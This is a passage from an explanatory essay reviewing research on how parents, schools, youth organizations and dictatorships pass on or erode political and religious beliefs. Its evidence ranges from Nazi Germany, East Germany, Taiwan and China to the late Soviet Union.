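Religion provides the most evidence. Bisin and Verdier's 2011 survey reports Danny Cohen-Zada's figures for American counties, in which the share of pupils who attend Catholic schools rises with the Catholic share of the population to about 8%, then falls. Part of the rise reflects there being more Catholics. A rough correction, assuming that all the pupils are Catholic, puts about 19% of Catholic children in these schools where Catholics are 30–40% of the population, and only 4% where they are 80–90%. Parents do seem to make less effort to pass on their faith when they are in the majority. But the corrected figure is also lower, about 10%, where Catholics are under a tenth of the population, perhaps because so small a minority can't fill a school of its own even if it wants one.

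The same survey describes an Egyptian study by Namoro and Roushdy, who found that parents passed on their preferred family size more successfully where fewer people shared it. Small American religious groups kept far more of their children than random copying would predict, but parental effort did not fall steadily as a group grew.

Substitution fails in some families. In *Social Networks and Parental Behavior in the Intergenerational Transmission of Religion*, Patacchini and Zenou (2011) used data on American teenagers who named their best friends and answered questions again as adults. Religious parents put more effort into religion when more of their child's friends were religious, the opposite of substitution, while non-religious parents behaved as Bisin and Verdier would expect. Patacchini and Zenou also cite a study of 32 countries in which family and community reinforced each other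 in making children religious.

If dissenting parents are like those religious parents, isolation will discourage them. Bisin and Verdier's 2001 paper models this case under the title "It takes a village to raise a child". In that model, a parent's teaching sticks only if the first outsider the child meets agrees with it, and whichever view starts below a critical share of the population dies out. That share is one half if both sides care equally about passing on their views. Keeping dissenters' children from meeting anyone else who agrees with their parents could therefore be enough to end dissent, even without an AI that converts the children.

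Parents' expectations might also discourage them from passing on dissent. In *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology* (2000), Bisin and Verdier let parents' teaching and political outcomes affect each other, and found that more than one expected outcome could be self-fulfilling. They modeled a democracy with majority voting, but dissenters under a dictatorship could also stop teaching their views to their children because they expect to lose, and then lose because they stopped.

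The clearest example of parents resisting a school comes from the United States, where 21 states banned teaching in foreign languages between 1917 and 1923, mainly to assimilate German speakers. Vasiliki Fouka's *Backlash* reports that the German-Americans affected were later more likely to marry within their group and give their children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. Fouka (2023) cites German-language Sunday schools and church services as direct evidence that families made up for what the schools had dropped. In Indonesia, the government built tens of thousands of secular primary schools in the 1970s. Carvalho and colleagues describe how religious Muslims responded by opening Islamic schools nearby. Japan suppressed Christianity in the seventeenth century, and sects of hidden Christians emerged when the country reopened in the nineteenth.

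Governments have also succeeded in shaping identity through schools. Carvalho and colleagues cite bilingual schooling in Catalonia, which increased Catalan identity and support for independence, and French schools, which spread a national identity without eliminating the Breton one. They say it is extremely hard to find cases where a government entirely eliminated a minority trait without genocide.

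Nearly all of these minorities had a language or a religion, sustained by rituals, marriages and often buildings. Political dissent usually has none of these. A family that thinks the ruling party is corrupt has no equivalent of Sunday school for its children, so the survival of Bretons and Catholics may make political dissent look more durable than it is.

### Fear, adulthood and half-belief

In these models, teaching dissent takes only a parent's time and effort. Under a dictatorship, the parent may also lose a job or go to prison. In Bisin and Verdier's simplest version, doubling the burden of teaching halves how much of it parents do. Fear also silences dissenters outside the family, so a child who copies a random adult may copy someone who is only pretending to believe. The child might come to believe sincerely, or might learn to pretend too.

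Children in the models also form their views once and never change them. Real people's political views are still forming in their early twenties, and the officials in Caplan's account lost their faith even later. The 2% adjustment is a crude stand-in for everything that influences people after their upbringing and schooling.

The model also treats everyone as either a believer or a dissenter, with no one indifferent. Some later models, which Bisin and Verdier (2023) review in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, allow degrees of belief. If each child's view is a fixed blend of the parent's and society's, the whole population usually drifts towards one shared view. If every child's blend also included an AI that never departed from the official line, that line would eventually become the shared view. But if parents choose how hard they try to pass on their views, and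 their dislike of other views rises disproportionately with distance from their own, moderates can disappear while both extremes survive. A regime facing such parents might end up with fewer lukewarm citizens and more committed opponents.

People do not usually copy others at random, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution*. They may prefer to copy successful or famous people. One admired singer who doubts the regime could therefore matter more than a thousand unknown dissenters. Similarly, if teenagers find the state's AI tutor embarrassing, *s* could be small even though every child uses the tutor daily.

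## How much have state schools and youth organizations changed beliefs?

Researchers can measure how far a regime's schools changed the opinions of the people who attended them, although nobody can look up the value of *s* for a real school system. It is hard to find anyone to compare these people with, because a dictatorship usually teaches all its children the same lessons and often takes over the newspapers and the police at about the same time. The best studies use accidents of timing that gave some children more of the regime's teaching than others, for reasons unrelated to their views.

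### Prejudice in Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany is the most extreme case. Teachers worked racial doctrine into every subject, including mathematics. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth 2015) quotes an exercise that called Jews aliens and had pupils calculate their share of the population, which was less than 1%. Outside school, children had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook covered racial ideology.

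Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of Nazi teaching half a century later. They used the German General Social Survey of 1996 and 2006, in which some 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities were asked seven questions about Jews. They classified respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave very hostile answers to all three questions asked only about Jews: whether Jews have too much influence, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

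About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. After allowing for education and other characteristics, the gap was 5.8 percentage points, or 3.9 points when compared only with others born before 1950. The 1930s cohort also averaged 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale covering all the questions. Still, about nine in ten of this cohort, who grew up under intense Nazi racial indoctrination, were not committed anti-Semites by this strict measure.

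Surprisingly, people born in the 1930s were only 6 to 15 when the war ended, so the youngest had barely started school under the Nazis. Most of the group's impressionable years came after the regime fell. This fits Henry and Sears's finding that prejudice against a group can form earlier than other political attitudes. But these people also lived through bombing, flight and hunger as children, and comparing birth cohorts cannot fully separate the effect of what they learned in class from that of everything else that happened to them.

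Men born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi teaching than other Germans but were no more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Women born in that decade were more likely to be, and both sexes were more hostile to Jews on average. Voigtländer and Voth think the men differed from the women because many of the most fanatical young men died. Such men often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi Party's own army, which suffered very heavy losses. As evidence, they show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the survey in places with more anti-Semitic activity. Fighting or captivity might also have changed the minds of some who came home.

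Nazi teaching had a larger effect where people around the child were already prejudiced against Jews. Between 1890 and 1912, anti-Semitic parties won over 40% of the vote in some districts and nothing in others. In one of Voigtländer and Voth's estimates, being born in the 1930s added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed anti-Semites in districts where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had won 10%. Parents and neighbours in the latter districts presumably reinforced what the teacher said, as Neundorf and Pop-Eleches's framework predicts.

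Some of what Nazi schools taught also seems to have reached people who never attended them. In towns where the 1930s cohort was most extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than one would expect from the town's older voting record.

Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling was probably the most effective channel for making the Nazi-era cohorts more anti-Semitic. They reach this conclusion by elimination, because schools in every town taught Nazi lessons and there was no town without them to compare. Radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per head did vary from town to town, but none of them predicted how much more anti-Semitic these cohorts became.

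### One more year of school in East Germany and Taiwan

East Germany's collapse created a cleaner comparison, because it cut short the communist schooling of some pupils and not others. When the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, people born in 1971 or earlier had already finished about twelve years of communist schooling. Those born in 1972 missed about one year, those born in 1973 missed about two, and so on down to children who had barely started school.

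Opinions differ between birth years for many reasons, but few of those reasons would make the trend bend at 1971. If it does bend there, the size of the bend gives the effect of schooling:

effect of one extra year = slope before 1971 − slope after 1971

As a made-up example, suppose support for capitalism rises by 1 percentage point with each birth year up to 1971 and by 4 points with each birth year after that. That would mean each year of communist schooling lowers support by 3 points.

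In late 1989 and 1990, East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research surveyed about 5,000 East Germans on capitalism, socialism and reunification with West Germany. An extra year of communist schooling made both sexes less favourable to capitalism and reunification, and the largest estimate for any question was 6.7 percentage points. The survey's timing is useful because the younger respondents had missed communist lessons but had not yet received West German ones. The estimates are uncertain, however, because few respondents were born close to 1971. They also describe the last years of school, when ideological teaching was heaviest, so multiplying them by twelve would exaggerate the effect of all twelve years.

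More than 25 years later, the effect remained only in men. In surveys from 2016 to 2019, an extra year of communist schooling made men less satisfied with the market economy, less willing to call East Germany a dictatorship and more likely to support Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a radical-right party. The estimates for women were five to ten times smaller, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. West Germans of the same ages show no bend at 1971, so the cause of the East German bend must be specific to the East. By the time of these surveys, however, an extra year of communist schooling also meant one year less in the schools of united Germany, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

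The lasting effect on these men may have been distance from the new political order more than belief in socialism, since East German teachers did not train pupils to vote for the radical right.

The women's results also complicate Pop-Eleches and Tucker's finding that communism influenced women less than men. By 1990, East German women had absorbed about as much communist ideology as men, but they seem to have lost it afterwards, possibly because they adapted better to the new system. Younger East German women increasingly outperformed men in school after reunification, but there is only suggestive evidence that this changed their politics.

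Taiwan provides a similar comparison. The Kuomintang, Chiang Kai-shek's party, ruled the island under martial law until July 1987 and filled school lessons with material promoting loyalty to the party and its leader. That September, the education ministry began removing most of it. Taiwanese children started school in September if they had turned six by the end of August, so a child born in August 1975 had six years of the old lessons and one born in September 1975 had five.

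*Good bye Chiang Kai-shek?* (Bai and Li, 2020) used this cut-off to compare people born in the same year. An average of about 23 years later, an extra year of authoritarian schooling still made people less favourable to democracy, less likely to vote, more likely to support the Kuomintang and less likely to call themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese. It had no effect on attitudes to unification with China, a topic whose teaching had hardly changed.

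Children born in September are also older than their classmates, which might affect them in other ways. Bai and Li checked this with people born between 1960 and 1968, who did all their schooling under the old system, and found no difference between those born on either side of the cut-off. As in East Germany, the lasting effects appeared in men but not in women. Bai and Li suggest this is because tradition had long kept women out of politics. Without a survey from the 1980s, nobody can tell whether Taiwanese women never believed the lessons or believed them at first and later stopped.

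From 2006, high schools in democratic Taiwan taught Taiwan's history separately from China's and at greater length, to strengthen Taiwanese identity. Hong and Lyu (2024), in *Not Always a Panacea*, found that pupils became more likely to report a strong Taiwanese identity and also, as an unintended result, a strong Chinese one. The new lessons made pupils think more about identity and look for information on both sides. A state that curated the information available to such pupils could decide what they found.

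### New textbooks in China

*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured indoctrination by a government still in power, whereas the Nazi and East German studies examine regimes that had already fallen. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high-school textbooks, including ones for a rewritten Politics course that the government openly designed to shape pupils' views. Provinces switched in different years, and each gave the new books only to pupils entering high school. Pupils who had already started used the old books for all three years.

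In spring 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Thirteen provinces had switched books during those years. The method, known as difference in differences, compares the change between year groups in a province that switched with the change between the same year groups in provinces that did not:

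attitude = cohort average + province average + β × (1 if new textbook, 0 if old) + everything else

The cohort average accounts for whatever affected all students of one age, and the province average accounts for lasting differences between provinces such as Beijing and Yunnan. β is the effect of the new books after both adjustments.

| Topic | Students who used the new textbooks |
|---|---|
| Government officials | Trusted them more and thought bribery less common and less useful |
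| Democracy | Saw China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestricted democracy |
| Economy | Were more sceptical of free markets |
| National and ethnic identity | Showed no clear change |
| Environment | Moved slightly away from the government's goal, though not by a statistically clear amount |
| Political activity | Showed no clear change |
| Personal investments | Were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds |

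The attitudes that clearly changed moved by about 10–20% of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people won over among those who would not otherwise have held the view. If 60% of students would trust the courts anyway and a new book raises this to 64%, it has persuaded 4 of the remaining 40, a rate of 10%. The median rate across their questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. For comparison, they cite estimates of 3–8% for the American channel Fox News.

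The Communist Party controlled the old textbooks as well as the new ones, so the study measures how much a revision added to the indoctrination students were already receiving. The total effect of Party schooling could be much larger, so 8% is not a reliable value for *s*.

Students may also have repeated what they thought the government wanted to hear. But the survey was confidential and avoided exam-style questions, and the answers do not look rehearsed. On a five-point scale of trust in local government, the most common answer was 3 with both the old and new textbooks, while the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points with the new ones. Trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organizations did not rise, so the new books had not simply made students more trusting or agreeable. Students may still have answered cautiously.

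Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates took part. Cantoni and colleagues later brought a paper version to the dormitories and persuaded 347 students who had skipped the first survey to fill it in. The results of the two surveys mostly agreed, except on political activity and on how far ordinary people can judge their leaders. A larger limitation is that the students were not typical. They were some of China's best exam-takers, had studied their textbooks unusually hard, and had left high school at most about four years earlier. But many future officials study at Peking University, and according to Caplan, officials are the people whose faith matters most.

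Students' beliefs may have changed partly because the new textbooks taught them facts. The word "election" appears twice in the old Politics books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new books were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads. Learning this might lead a student to see China as more democratic on the basis of a true, though carefully chosen, fact.

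### What youth organizations added

Dictatorships rarely rely on schools alone to teach their ideology. The Komsomol in the Soviet Union and the Free German Youth in East Germany enrolled teenagers from the age of 14 and organized their meetings, camps and volunteer work. Youth organizations might influence beliefs more than textbooks do because they work through friends, as the Bennington students' experience suggests. But their effect is hard to measure separately from that of schools.

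In Nazi Germany, school and the Hitler Youth were both universal, so Voigtländer and Voth could not say which changed children's beliefs more. Children joined the Nazi youth organizations at ten, so those born in the late 1930s were too young to join before the war ended. Comparing them with children born a few years earlier might isolate the effect of membership, but the older children had also spent longer in Nazi schools.

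The East German comparison also can't separate the effect of schooling from that of the youth organization. Pupils who missed two years of communist schooling also missed up to two years in the Free German Youth, so the bend at 1971 reflects both.

Comparing members with non-members does not show how much a youth organization changed beliefs. Joining the Komsomol or the Free German Youth was voluntary on paper, but teenagers who refused could be denied a university place. Many who refused came from religious or otherwise unusual families and would have held different views anyway. A convincing study would need an organization that opened in some districts years before others, while the schools stayed the same.

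Membership in a youth organization may also be a poor sign of belief. *Universities and Pro-government Mobilization in Autocratic Regimes* argues that authoritarian governments sustain loyal student organizations by offering career opportunities, particularly in the public sector. A student may therefore take part only to get a government job.

### Comparing indoctrination across countries

To learn whether indoctrination generally protects dictatorships, researchers need a measure that works in many countries, because evidence from four places is not enough. Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues built such a measure, V-Indoc, in *Varieties of Indoctrination*. They recruited 760 education experts to rate their countries for each year from 1945 to 2021, producing data on 160 countries.

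The main index measures the potential for indoctrination in schools by combining coherence and effort. Coherence covers whether the state sets the curriculum and approves the textbooks, and whether teachers can depart from them, have independent unions, and are hired or fired for political reasons. Effort covers compulsory political classes and a dominant ideology in history lessons. Separate indices measure how democratic and how patriotic the content is, because Neundorf and colleagues think democracies indoctrinate too. A democracy with a centralized civics course could score high on the main index.

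V-Indoc measures how governments try to indoctrinate pupils, but not whether pupils believed any of what they were taught. It also omits youth organizations, which differ too much between countries to compare easily. Its ratings are expert judgments. A statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher or less reliable than others, but some countries had only one expert.

*Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies* (Tetteh and Edgell, 2024) combined this index with expert ratings of how frequent and large mass mobilization was. The study compared each country with itself over time, using data from 97 countries for the years between 1950 and 2019 when each was an autocracy. Pro-democracy mobilization was 23% lower at the highest level of school indoctrination than at the lowest, while pro-autocracy mobilization was 97% higher. Total mobilization showed no clear relationship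 with indoctrination.

More education was associated with more pro-democracy mobilization. The estimated decrease in mobilization from the least to the most indoctrination was about as large as the increase associated with six extra years of average schooling. This might help explain why some dictatorships educate their people so thoroughly. After a civil war in 1859, for example, Chile's government built primary schools in the rebel provinces to teach obedience.

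Tetteh and Edgell's finding about pro-democracy mobilization loses statistical significance when they leave out Russia, but their finding about mobilization for autocracy holds whichever country they drop. They say their tests do not establish causation. A government that faces little opposition may, for example, find it easier to take control of the schools.

### Why indoctrination might keep people at home

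Even if school indoctrination does reduce protest, it could do so in three ways, which Tetteh and Edgell take from research on propaganda.

The first is persuasion, in which pupils come to believe that the regime deserves to rule and so have no wish to protest. This works best when the message is subtle and mixed with ordinary facts, as in a textbook.

A second explanation, the third-person effect, requires only that people think others have been persuaded. A student may consider the Politics course nonsense but assume that everyone else believes it. The student then expects few people to join a protest and stays at home, as do others who reason the same way. Tetteh and Edgell cite a survey by Huang and Cruz in which Chinese respondents were less willing to protest if they thought propaganda had made other people less willing.

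Propaganda can also show a regime's strength. Saparmurat Niyazov, the dictator of Turkmenistan, made schools teach a book he had written and said that anyone who read it three times would go to heaven. Few pupils may have believed this, but all of them learned that the state could make them study the book. Tetteh and Edgell describe survey experiments in China and Venezuela in which heavy-handed propaganda made people less willing to protest, even as it lowered their opinion of the regime.

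All three explanations predict less protest against the regime and larger crowds in favour of it, so a correlation between indoctrination and protest supports each equally. Timing might have helped distinguish them, because persuasion should build slowly as each new cohort leaves school, whereas a display of strength could work immediately. Tetteh and Edgell therefore measured both the previous year's indoctrination and the amount accumulated over earlier decades. But school systems change so rarely that the two measures had a correlation of 0.87, which was too high to separate their effects reliably.

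Choosing between the explanations requires evidence about what people think. *Children of the State* comes closer to providing it by combining records of twentieth-century school systems with individual survey answers. It reports that ideological education increases support for autocratic leadership. The Chinese and East German studies also found changes in opinion, which suggests that persuasion explains at least part of the effect in those two cases.

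Of the three, only persuasion would end disaffection. The other two leave unbelievers whose silence depends on what they think of their neighbours or the police. (The next section, "Why did people raised under indoctrination stop believing?", describes what can happen when that changes.)

### How far the averages reach

School indoctrination has changed beliefs in very different countries, in some cases for decades, but most of the measured changes are modest. They also vary widely by subject, sex and place. Chinese textbooks raised trust in officials but did not make students more environmentalist, and the effects of communist lessons in East Germany lasted in men but faded in women.

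Suppose trust in the government follows a bell curve and the least trusting 10% of people are disaffected. If a new curriculum raised everyone's trust by 0.2 standard deviations, the top of the usual range of effects in China, 6.9% of people would still be below the original cutoff. Reducing that to 0.1% would take a rise of about 1.8 standard deviations, nine times the Chinese figure and about six times the gap in average anti-Semitism that Voigtländer and Voth found in the 1930s cohort. The calculation also assumes that the most distrustful pupils are as easy to influence as everyone else, which the German evidence on local prejudice gives some reason to doubt.

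Both figures probably understate how much a school system can change beliefs while its regime is in power. The Chinese figure is only the difference in effect between two sets of Party textbooks, and the German one measures what remained of the effect half a century after Nazi rule ended.

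## Why did people raised under indoctrination stop believing?

In 1950 and 1951 the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System questioned about 3,000 refugees who had left the Soviet Union during or after the Second World War. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scholars' Examination of the Soviet System*, a summary of the project's first report, describes their "intense hatred" for the Communist Party and the people in power. But the youngest refugees took deprivation and political interference more for granted than their elders did. The young and the well educated were also the least hostile to the system, according to *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar, 1984).

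These refugees were far from typical. The Germans had taken most of them out of the country as prisoners of war or labourers, and they had then chosen not to go home. All of them hoped to stay in the West, which gave them a reason to sound anti-communist. Their hatred of the regime is therefore poor evidence of opinion at home, but what they still accepted is more informative, since people who had stayed behind probably accepted at least as much.

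A generation later, the pattern had reversed. The Soviet Interview Project, which Millar directed, interviewed 2,793 recent emigrants to the United States, nearly all in 1983. The young and well educated were the most critical, although they reported receiving more than their share of the material benefits. Most of these emigrants were Jewish and most had chosen to leave, so they weren't typical either. Still, fewer than half gave political reasons for leaving, and under 2% had joined a public protest or a job action.

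Each of the six causes below can explain why people lose a belief they grew up with. The causes overlap, and many people probably had more than one.

### 1. Experience contradicts doctrine

In its 1961 programme, the Soviet Communist Party promised abundance by 1980. Most of the emigrants in Millar's survey left around 1980, and 54% of those who answered said they had been very dissatisfied with consumer goods. On a scale from 1 (very satisfied) to 4 (very dissatisfied), goods averaged 3.26, compared with 2.29 for housing and 1.97 for jobs. The average for goods rose from 2.83 among people with seven or eight years of schooling to 3.55 among graduates.

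The Harvard team had concluded that the regime could win much more solid support by supplying more goods and better housing, easing the terror and making concessions to peasants. Stalin's successors did a good deal of this, and older people gave them some credit for it. They remembered Stalin's years as the worst period of Soviet history, while the young gave that place to Brezhnev's. Millar suggests that the young had learned only a sanitized history of Stalinism. If so, Soviet schools had hidden the very comparison that made the 1970s look good. (Some young people compared their lives with the West instead, as "What does outside information do to young people in closed societies?" explains.)

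In China, Mao encouraged students known as Red Guards to attack officials and teachers in 1966, then from 1968 sent millions of young townspeople to live in villages. They had been taught that the revolution had rescued the peasants, but many found the peasants hungry. Wei Jingsheng, a former Red Guard, heard villagers in Anhui describe the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. In 1978 he put up a wall poster in Beijing demanding democracy, and he later spent many years in prison.

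But hardship does not always have this effect. Xi Jinping was also a teenager when he went to a poor village, where he spent about seven years. He repeatedly applied to join the Party until it accepted him, and he now leads it. Memoirs of lost faith can't show how common Wei's reaction was compared with Xi's.

### 2. Rituals lose their meaning

In *Everything was forever, until it was no more*, the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak describes members of the Komsomol, the Soviet Communist Party's youth league, who grew up between the 1960s and the 1980s. In his account, nobody after Stalin had the authority to decide what was correct doctrine, so officials protected themselves by copying phrases from earlier texts, and political language stopped changing. Members voted for resolutions they had barely listened to, because voting kept the local branch running and left everyone free to do other things.

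According to the website dekoder, Komsomol members who went through the motions while staying inwardly detached created free space for themselves. Leningrad's Komsomol sheltered an alternative music and theatre scene that it officially condemned. Yurchak knew this first-hand because he managed one of the rock bands.

About half of the emigrants interviewed had taken part in official public organizations shortly before applying to leave, nearly 20% of them as leaders or activists. Graduates were almost twice as active as people with only a general secondary education, and were also the most critical. This compares groups, so it does not prove that the same people were both active and critical, but it suggests that the Komsomol's membership figures were a poor measure of belief.

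Yurchak's evidence is narrower than his book's subtitle, *The Last Soviet Generation*, implies. Kormina's *A Review of Alexei Yurchak, Eto bylo navsegda, poka ne konchilos* points out that Yurchak's main character is a Leningrader with an engineering degree who uses the Komsomol to get ahead. *Socialist in Form* (Platt and Nathans, 2011) notes that Yurchak also limits himself to asking why people did not expect the Soviet collapse, and does not try to explain what caused it. Empty ritual may not make anyone disbelieve, but it can leave people so little attached to the doctrine that they hardly miss it.

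### 3. The people who pass on the doctrine do not believe it

A regime needs teachers and officials to deliver its message, but they may have learned only to sound convinced. The best evidence comes from East Germany, which introduced compulsory military service for men in 1962. In *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats*, De Juan, Haaß and Pierskalla estimate that each conscript sat through 600 to 1,000 hours of political education in 18 months.

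Men aged 26 or over in 1962 almost all escaped the draft. *The Partial Effectiveness of Indoctrination in Autocracies* (De Juan, Haass and Pierskalla, 2021) compares them with slightly younger men, using the state's personnel files on more than 370,000 cadres, the managers and administrators whose careers it planned. By the age of 50, 49% of the men who had been 24 in 1962 held posts in the nomenklatura, the regime's list of important positions, compared with 45% of those who had been 26. Women did not serve, and the careers of women of those two ages differed little.

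Conscription seemed to produce more committed officials, but other evidence suggested they were pretending. Those who had been conscripted were more likely to join organizations such as the German-Soviet friendship society, but less likely to volunteer for jobs in them, such as treasurer. They also took part less once they reached senior posts. In surveys, men who had served gave more socialist answers than other men before 1989 and less socialist answers afterwards. De Juan and colleagues conclude that political training had mainly taught recruits what their superiors wanted to hear.

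This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The earlier surveys asked about Marxism-Leninism and pride in the socialist state, while the later one, from 1991 and 1992, asked about matters such as rent control and the right to work. It included only 557 men. Some veterans may also have believed sincerely in 1985 and changed their minds when the state collapsed.

The study also covers administrators more than teachers. *Children of the State* provides evidence on teachers from 29 European countries. More schooling usually goes with less support for autocratic leaders, but this link was weaker where the state had set ideological requirements for teachers, whatever the curriculum contained. Who teaches seems to matter as well as what they teach. But the data record what governments required of teachers, which can differ from what teachers believed. When Fascist Italy made 1,225 professors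 swear loyalty to the regime, only about a dozen refused, and it is hard to believe that all the others were Fascists.

### 4. Family and church teach otherwise

Poland's communist government removed religious lessons from state schools in 1961, and the Catholic Church taught them in its parishes instead. Children could hear one account of the world from a teacher and another from a priest in the same week. When Pope John Paul II, a Pole, visited in 1979, people in the enormous crowds saw how many others shared their loyalties. The independent trade union Solidarity formed the following year and soon had nearly ten million members. But the strikes that produced it began over meat prices, so Poland illustrates the first cause as well as this one.

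Churches could preserve older loyalties without preaching politics. In *Crucibles of Political Loyalty* (2006), the political scientist Jason Wittenberg compared how Hungarian communities voted before and after communist rule. Many that had supported the right in the 1940s did so again in 1990, although most of the original voters had died or grown old. Wittenberg attributes much of this continuity to local clergy, who kept people coming to church, where they stayed in contact with neighbours who held similar views. In Bisin and Verdier's "village" model, dissenting parents need this kind of community for their children to keep the beliefs they teach.

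Some parents who opposed the regime hid their views until their children were older. Time's *Soviet Syndrome* describes "Oleg", a writer's son whom the Harvard team interviewed after he fled to the West. His parents said nothing against the regime when he was young, and at school he became a fanatical member of the Pioneers, the Party's organization for younger children. As he grew older, they gradually changed his mind. Years of unopposed schooling did not make his belief permanent, because his parents could still talk to him once he was old enough to keep a secret. One case cannot show how often this worked, and children whose parents failed would have had less reason to flee, so the team was less likely to interview them.

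### 5. Coercion provokes rejection

If repression turns people against a regime's ideology, they should avoid that ideology's label once they are free to. Dinas and Northmore-Ball's *The Ideological Shadow of Authoritarianism* (2019) tested this with surveys of about two million people in 50 countries, who placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). After right-wing dictatorships, people placed themselves 0.2 to 0.3 points further left than people in long-established democracies, and this gap shrank over the next two decades.

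After communist rule there was no overall gap, because people born between 1930 and 1950 leaned left, which offset the rightward lean of people born later. Dinas and Northmore-Ball think the older group had absorbed the most intense communist indoctrination, while the younger group had grown up after Stalin, when it was weaker. Among dictatorships of the same kind, heavier indoctrination pulled people towards the old regime's side, while heavier repression pushed them away from it, though the repression result is statistically weak for right-wing dictatorships.

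These surveys measure only how people label themselves, and they were taken after the regime had fallen. As Dinas and Northmore-Ball acknowledge, people who still sympathize with a fallen dictator may find it embarrassing to say so. The pattern also varies across countries. *Alternative Legacies of Authoritarianism* (2021) reports a "pro-dictator bias" in countries where the old rulers negotiated their exit and their party remained strong.

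In Hong Kong, people rejected the lessons themselves. In 2012 the government planned to make "moral and national education" compulsory in schools. A teaching booklet it had funded praised China's ruling party as progressive, selfless and united. Pupils led by Joshua Wong, then 15, joined parents and teachers in occupying the area outside the government's headquarters, and in September the government dropped the requirement.

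Those pupils had grown up with a free press and the right to protest, so their case shows how people resist indoctrination when it is new to them, not how they escape it after a childhood of nothing else. Their victory also did not last. A national security law made such protests far more dangerous, and by 2024 Hong Kong's curriculum included compulsory patriotic education, as *Children of the State* describes.

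### 6. People judge the rulers by the doctrine

Some of the regimes' most troublesome critics had been their best pupils. In February 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes as betrayals of Lenin, which gave loyal communists a way to criticize the system in its own terms. (Some of them later came to power with Gorbachev. See "Does the replacement of generations change regimes?") In Budapest, thousands of people attended debates at the Petőfi Circle, a discussion club that belonged to the official youth league. Hungarians revolted that October, and workers elected councils to run their factories, which the country's rulers had claimed the workers already ran. Soviet troops crushed the revolt.

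In Poland, Jacek Kuroń and Karol Modzelewski wrote an open letter to the Party in 1965. They used Marx's analysis of class to argue that Party officials had become a new ruling class that exploited the workers, and they went to prison for it.

Alexander Dubček, who led the Prague Spring of 1968, had an almost perfect communist upbringing. His parents moved to the Soviet Union to help build socialism when he was a small child, and he later studied at the Party's college in Moscow. As head of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party, he relaxed censorship and promised "socialism with a human face". He still believed in socialism but thought the existing way of ruling fell short of it. The Soviet Union invaded that August.

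Better teaching could strengthen this cause, because pupils who take equality seriously are more likely to notice the special shops for officials. A regime could protect itself by teaching something vaguer, such as love of country and respect for order, which would give critics fewer standards to judge it by. But a vague creed is harder to teach. Dinas and Northmore-Ball give this as one reason why military dictatorships indoctrinated people less successfully than communist ones.

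### Rejecting the rulers and keeping the values

People who lost faith in the rulers often kept much of what the rulers had taught. Refugees in the Harvard Project who hated the Party commonly wanted to keep public medical care and state ownership of heavy industry but abolish collective farms. Millar reports that emigrants in 1983 favoured private farming and public medical care about equally strongly. Using 157 surveys from 88 countries, Pop-Eleches and Tucker found in *Communist Legacies and Left Authoritarianism* that people who had lived under communism were more likely to combine left-wing and authoritarian views.

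Indoctrination can't explain all of the support for public medical care, which is also popular in countries that never had a communist government. But these findings show that a regime can teach people its values and still fail to win their consent to its rule. People who believe the state should provide for everyone have a clear reason to resent a state that provides badly.

### Hidden disbelief, or belief that had not yet broken?

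The six causes don't establish when people stopped believing. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that many had stopped long before anyone noticed. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants out of fear of the consequences of honesty. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must openly oppose the regime before that person will.

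A version of one of his examples has ten people with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person protests alone, and nobody follows, because the next two are waiting for a second protester. Now suppose one of those two has a bad week and becomes willing to join a single protester. Once two people are protesting, a third joins, then a fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. Hardly anyone's private opinion has changed. An opinion poll the day before would have found nine supporters out of ten and would not have shown how close the regime was to falling.

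Polls in dictatorships mislead for the same reason, since an interviewer might also report what people say. Millar doubted that people inside the Soviet Union would have answered political questions candidly, even if researchers could have interviewed a representative sample. Researchers can partly get round this with a list experiment. They show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with, but a random half of the sample also sees a sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing who they are.

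Kuran assumes that people have a settled private opinion to hide, but Yurchak doubts this. ARTMargins' *Interview with Alexei Yurchak* explains that his book rejects the usual division of late Soviet life into opposites, such as official and unofficial culture. Many of the people he describes cared about socialist ideals, ignored the speeches and never asked themselves whether they believed in the system. They had a belief of sorts but no occasion to test it until the late 1980s.

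The emigrant interviews offer some evidence that people were discontented before they were free to say so. Millar reports that husbands and wives closely agreed on how satisfied they had been with Soviet housing, jobs, medical care and goods, even when interviewers questioned them separately. That suggests they were remembering real grievances. But couples may also have settled on a shared story after leaving, and people can be unhappy with the shops and still believe in the system.

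Silence can eventually create belief, too. Kuran argues that when people keep an objection to themselves for long enough, their children may never hear it or think of it, and eventually nobody holds it. This did not happen in the Soviet Union, where young people in the 1970s could see for themselves that the shops were empty and were more critical than young people in the 1940s had been.

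## Does the replacement of generations change regimes?

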